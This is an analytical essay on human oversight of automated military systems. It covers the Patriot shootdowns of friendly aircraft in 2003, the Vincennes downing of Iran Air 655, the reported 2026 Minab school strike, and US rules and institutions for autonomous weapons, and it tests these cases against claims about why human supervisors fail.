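In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out threats and waits for an operator to approve each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in a lower and more cluttered sky, where it can more easily mistake a friendly jet for a missile. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

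In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot crews fought Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the interception. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the crews shot none down. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks this success made the Army complacent. After the war, the Army cut the crews' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

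During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the number of deaths at three.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence. Kahn and colleagues say that Patriot was sometimes in semi-automatic mode, and that a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified target. That target was presumably the Tornado, since Hawley says the units involved in the second shootdown were in automatic mode.

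After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left the units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the units were still in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. A Patriot interceptor switches to its own seeker near its target, and this one's seeker found an F-18.

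The standby rule should have given the director a chance to prevent the shot. It failed because the director had either forgotten or never known what mode the units were in.

The crew's screens showed an incoming missile, and Hawley doubts that they ever knew for certain they had fired at an aircraft. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence to abort this one. It recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair, since the board knew the outcome and the crews had acted as the Army trained them to. Elish would probably call the director's position a moral crumple zone.

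Hawley does not say how many seconds either crew had. The best indication is an email in which Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His description suggests that the crews were more like the idle monitors Bainbridge describes than clerks with a long queue.

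### How a reliable system can be wrong 18% of the time

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 5% to 48%.

The 18% is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly aircraft, not the chance that Patriot would misclassify a friendly aircraft. If, to use an invented figure, friendly aircraft flew past Patriot units 40,000 times and the system mistook only two of them for missiles, it would be right about friendly aircraft 99.995% of the time. Even if the other nine targets were real missiles, two of the 11 targets, or 18%, would still be friendly aircraft, because friendly aircraft were so much more common than missiles.

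A crew that is told only the first figure will trust the system when it reports a missile. The same can happen with an agent that is right in almost every case but asks for approval only in unusual ones. Its overseers need to know what share of those requests is mistaken, which a supplier's overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

### What the Army fixed

Before the war, Patriot training focused on certifying crews for duty. The Army's board criticised it for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Kahn and colleagues describe crews who learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

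The table shows which changes the Army and Air Force had made by 2017, according to Hawley.

| Change | Status in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Accept that the system can be wrong | Made |
| Add checks to decisions to fire | Made |
| Require Air Force approval for every shot | Made after the second shootdown and still in force |
| Train crews on similar incidents and teach them to question the system's classifications | Made |
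| Lengthen training substantially | Not made |
| Adopt new training methods | Recommended but not made |
| Keep people in the job long enough to become expert | Not made |

The military changed who may fire but did much less to improve crews' judgement. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when a test did not follow the script. This suggests that the new lessons prepared crews more for the circumstances of past accidents than for unfamiliar ones.

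The Air Force's approval rule is hard to evaluate because Patriot fired no more shots in that war and no more ballistic missiles arrived. Hawley points out that a missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval, so the rule might have failed in a different way. The rule also differs from the one in the authority claim, which is about permission to stop a system. The Air Force required permission to fire, and nothing in Hawley's account suggests that operators needed permission to stop.

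Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and the Army asked his laboratory to investigate after the shootdowns. However, the Army board and the Defense Science Board made several of the same criticisms. Hawley also doubts his own remedy, because he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job. He thinks people are so bad at monitoring a system like this that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise it reliably.

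### The Navy's approach

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two do similar work but the Army and Navy have organised their crews differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Automatic mode as the default | A preference for decisions by people |
| Identifying an aircraft | Crews tended to accept the system's answer | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do the work by hand |
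| Training | Drills | Continuous, with warnings that parts of the system can fail |
| Automatic identification | One mode | Separate sets of rules that the crew can switch on one at a time |

The first three rows show organisational differences, and they suggest that an institution can make the same kind of automation more or less dependent on human judgement. The last row shows a difference in design. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence what it does. An Aegis crew can, for instance, let the system discard false radar tracks while keeping other decisions for itself. The software could therefore explain part of any difference in results.

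Kahn and colleagues also do not report how often Aegis ships fired or how many of their targets were friendly, so the Navy's error rate could be lower or higher than 18%.

Crews that prefer human judgement aren't necessarily slower to shoot. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe, which sends aircraft a radio query and waits for a coded reply, may be faulty. It advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual tells sailors to assume the contact is an enemy.

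### The Vincennes

In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The Vincennes was one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would have justified firing in self-defence.

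The crew was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. People who expect an attack can read an ambiguous report as the start of one, and this crew seems to have misread a report that was clear.

This is the opposite of the Patriot failures, in which people trusted a system that was wrong. Several trained people and a captain with the authority to hold fire did not prevent it. Cases like this one weigh against adding human judgement to every decision by an AI agent, because people with the power to correct the agent can also overrule it when it is right.

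The Vincennes shootdown less clearly shows a failure of the Navy's training. Kahn and colleagues illustrate that training mainly with the 1991 manual, which the Navy wrote three years after the shootdown. The manual may therefore reflect lessons from the shootdown rather than the training the crew had received.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recommended further study of how stress affects crews on such ships. It also asked the Navy to consider showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which worked on training and displays for crews who have to act quickly on unclear information. The Navy tried to help crews judge better, whereas the Air Force responded to the Patriot shootdowns by moving the decision to someone else.

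### The school in Minab

Armed forces now also use AI to help choose targets. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn separate three stages, in which leaders decide to start an operation, staff choose targets during it, and operators use weapons against those targets. AI that recommends targets belongs to the second stage and is not itself a weapon. The US military used one such system, Maven, during its 2026 operation in Iran.

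On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Sgourdou (2026), writing in HuffPost Greece, puts the death toll at 168 schoolgirls and relays a CNN report that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old information in a target database.

That report is so far an allegation, but if an official inquiry confirms it, Minab will support the claim about earlier warnings. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon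 Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), from the left-leaning American news site Common Dreams.

AI's role is even less certain. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer as saying that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's interpretation. Maven's use in the same operation doesn't show that it recommended the school as a target, and an out-of-date database can mislead a human planner as easily as an AI system.

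The published reporting on Minab has not established who received the warnings, whether those people could remove a target from the list, or how many targets each person had to check. An investigator would need these facts to test the six claims. The number of targets per person would be relevant to the workload claim.

### What the rules require of commanders

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

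The phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. For about 20 years, air defence systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined either. Hawley saw developers and commanders insist that they met this requirement when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. The Patriot crews of 2003 could probably have claimed to meet the current standard too, since people at the controls could stop the missile.

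In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would specify in more detail what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in its actions or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

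The repository is the most useful of these ideas for testing the warning claim, because it would record near misses before anyone knew which would matter. The draft law would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, which might expose crews to the unscripted situations that Patriot crews still handled badly. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In October, Horowitz and Kahn still described the law as a draft, and they criticised its level of detail.

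The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to software such as Maven, which only helps people choose what to attack. An armed force could therefore follow the directive and still have no rule about how long an analyst must spend on a suggested target.

### A new command, and who answers for it

The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. Officials are to consult Congress before the end of 2026 about giving the command purchasing powers and some of the powers of a military service. If Congress does not pass a law, the defence secretary can delegate the powers already available. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and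 the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The memo tasks the command with building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, working with industry and the rest of the military. According to Vincent, it doesn't specify who would be accountable if one of them killed the wrong people. The memo would therefore change responsibility for supplying these systems much more clearly than responsibility for using them.

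Other new bodies will share the work. In July, the defence secretary ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Each military service will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Suppose a drone attacks a fishing boat because of a known software fault. The portfolio manager may have bought the drone, a service component may have trained the crew, and a regional commander may have ordered the patrol. Each could reasonably believe that someone else was responsible for grounding the drone until the fault was fixed.

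Centralising could also help, because officials who find a fault in one service's drones may not know that another service uses the same software. A single command could warn every unit at once, provided it has the authority to ground drones it doesn't operate.

The memo also required officials to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. This addresses one of the problems that Hawley says the Army never fixed. If soldiers can spend a career with uncrewed systems, they may stay in one job long enough to learn when not to trust the machine. The benefit depends on what they do in that time, since they could spend ten years practising rote drills.

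### What secrecy hides

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A report on how Patriot misclassified a Tornado as a missile could help an enemy disguise a missile as a Tornado. But secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. Sagan found both motives in the history of nuclear weapons.

Wreckage and civilian deaths are hard to keep secret, so the public usually learns what happened long before it learns who was on duty, what they could see and whether anyone had objected. If a published account mentions no objection, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody objected. Hawley, for example, wrote his warning in 1992, but the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of it until 2005, two years after the shootdowns.

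As in hospitals and utilities, successes are even harder to find, because journalists have nothing to investigate when a Patriot crew notices a false track and holds fire. The 2003 shootdowns may also be unusually well documented because they killed allied and American aircrew, which gave the British government and the US Navy their own reasons to find out what happened.

Militaries could publish more without helping an enemy. They could report how many people were on a shift, how many months of experience they had, whether they had the authority to stop an engagement, and how many times the same fault had been reported before. These details reveal little about how a radar works. The Senate's repository could collect them, and researchers with security clearance could publish totals. The researchers would also need the number of uneventful engagements.

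### Coding the cases

Patriot's record supports the claim about practice. The crews had too little training and experience to question the system, which helped cause both shootdowns. The record also supports the claim about warnings. The Army knew of close calls and of similar incidents in tests, and had Hawley's paper, but continued to use automatic mode. An Army specialist who investigated the shootdowns told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

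The evidence supports the authority claim less well. Operators could refuse a shot or abort a missile in flight, and the board's reprimand makes sense only if the tactical director was free to do so. But as in the 2003 blackout, people who don't know that anything is wrong have no reason to use their authority, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

The Patriot engagements provide no evidence for the other three claims. General Vane's remark about boredom suggests that overload was not the problem, but it does not include a count of the tracks each operator had to judge. Nobody raised a warning during either engagement, so there was no delay in passing one on. Hawley does not say whether any one person was accountable for the automatic mode.

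The design explanation fits the Patriot case as well as the claims about practice and warning do. Either separate commands for "ready" and "fire" or a crew that understood automatic mode would probably have been enough to save the F-18.

The Vincennes shootdown is not evidence for or against any of the six claims, because they concern people who fail to stop a system's mistake, and the ship's system was right. A clearer display might have prevented the shootdown, but so might a crew that had practised under similar stress.

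| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice claim | Supports | Silent | Silent |
| Authority claim | Contradicts, weakly | Silent | Silent |
| Warning claim | Supports | Silent | Silent, unless an inquiry confirms the reported warnings |
| Workload, owner and time claims | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Design explanation | Fits equally well | Fits equally well | Not yet known |
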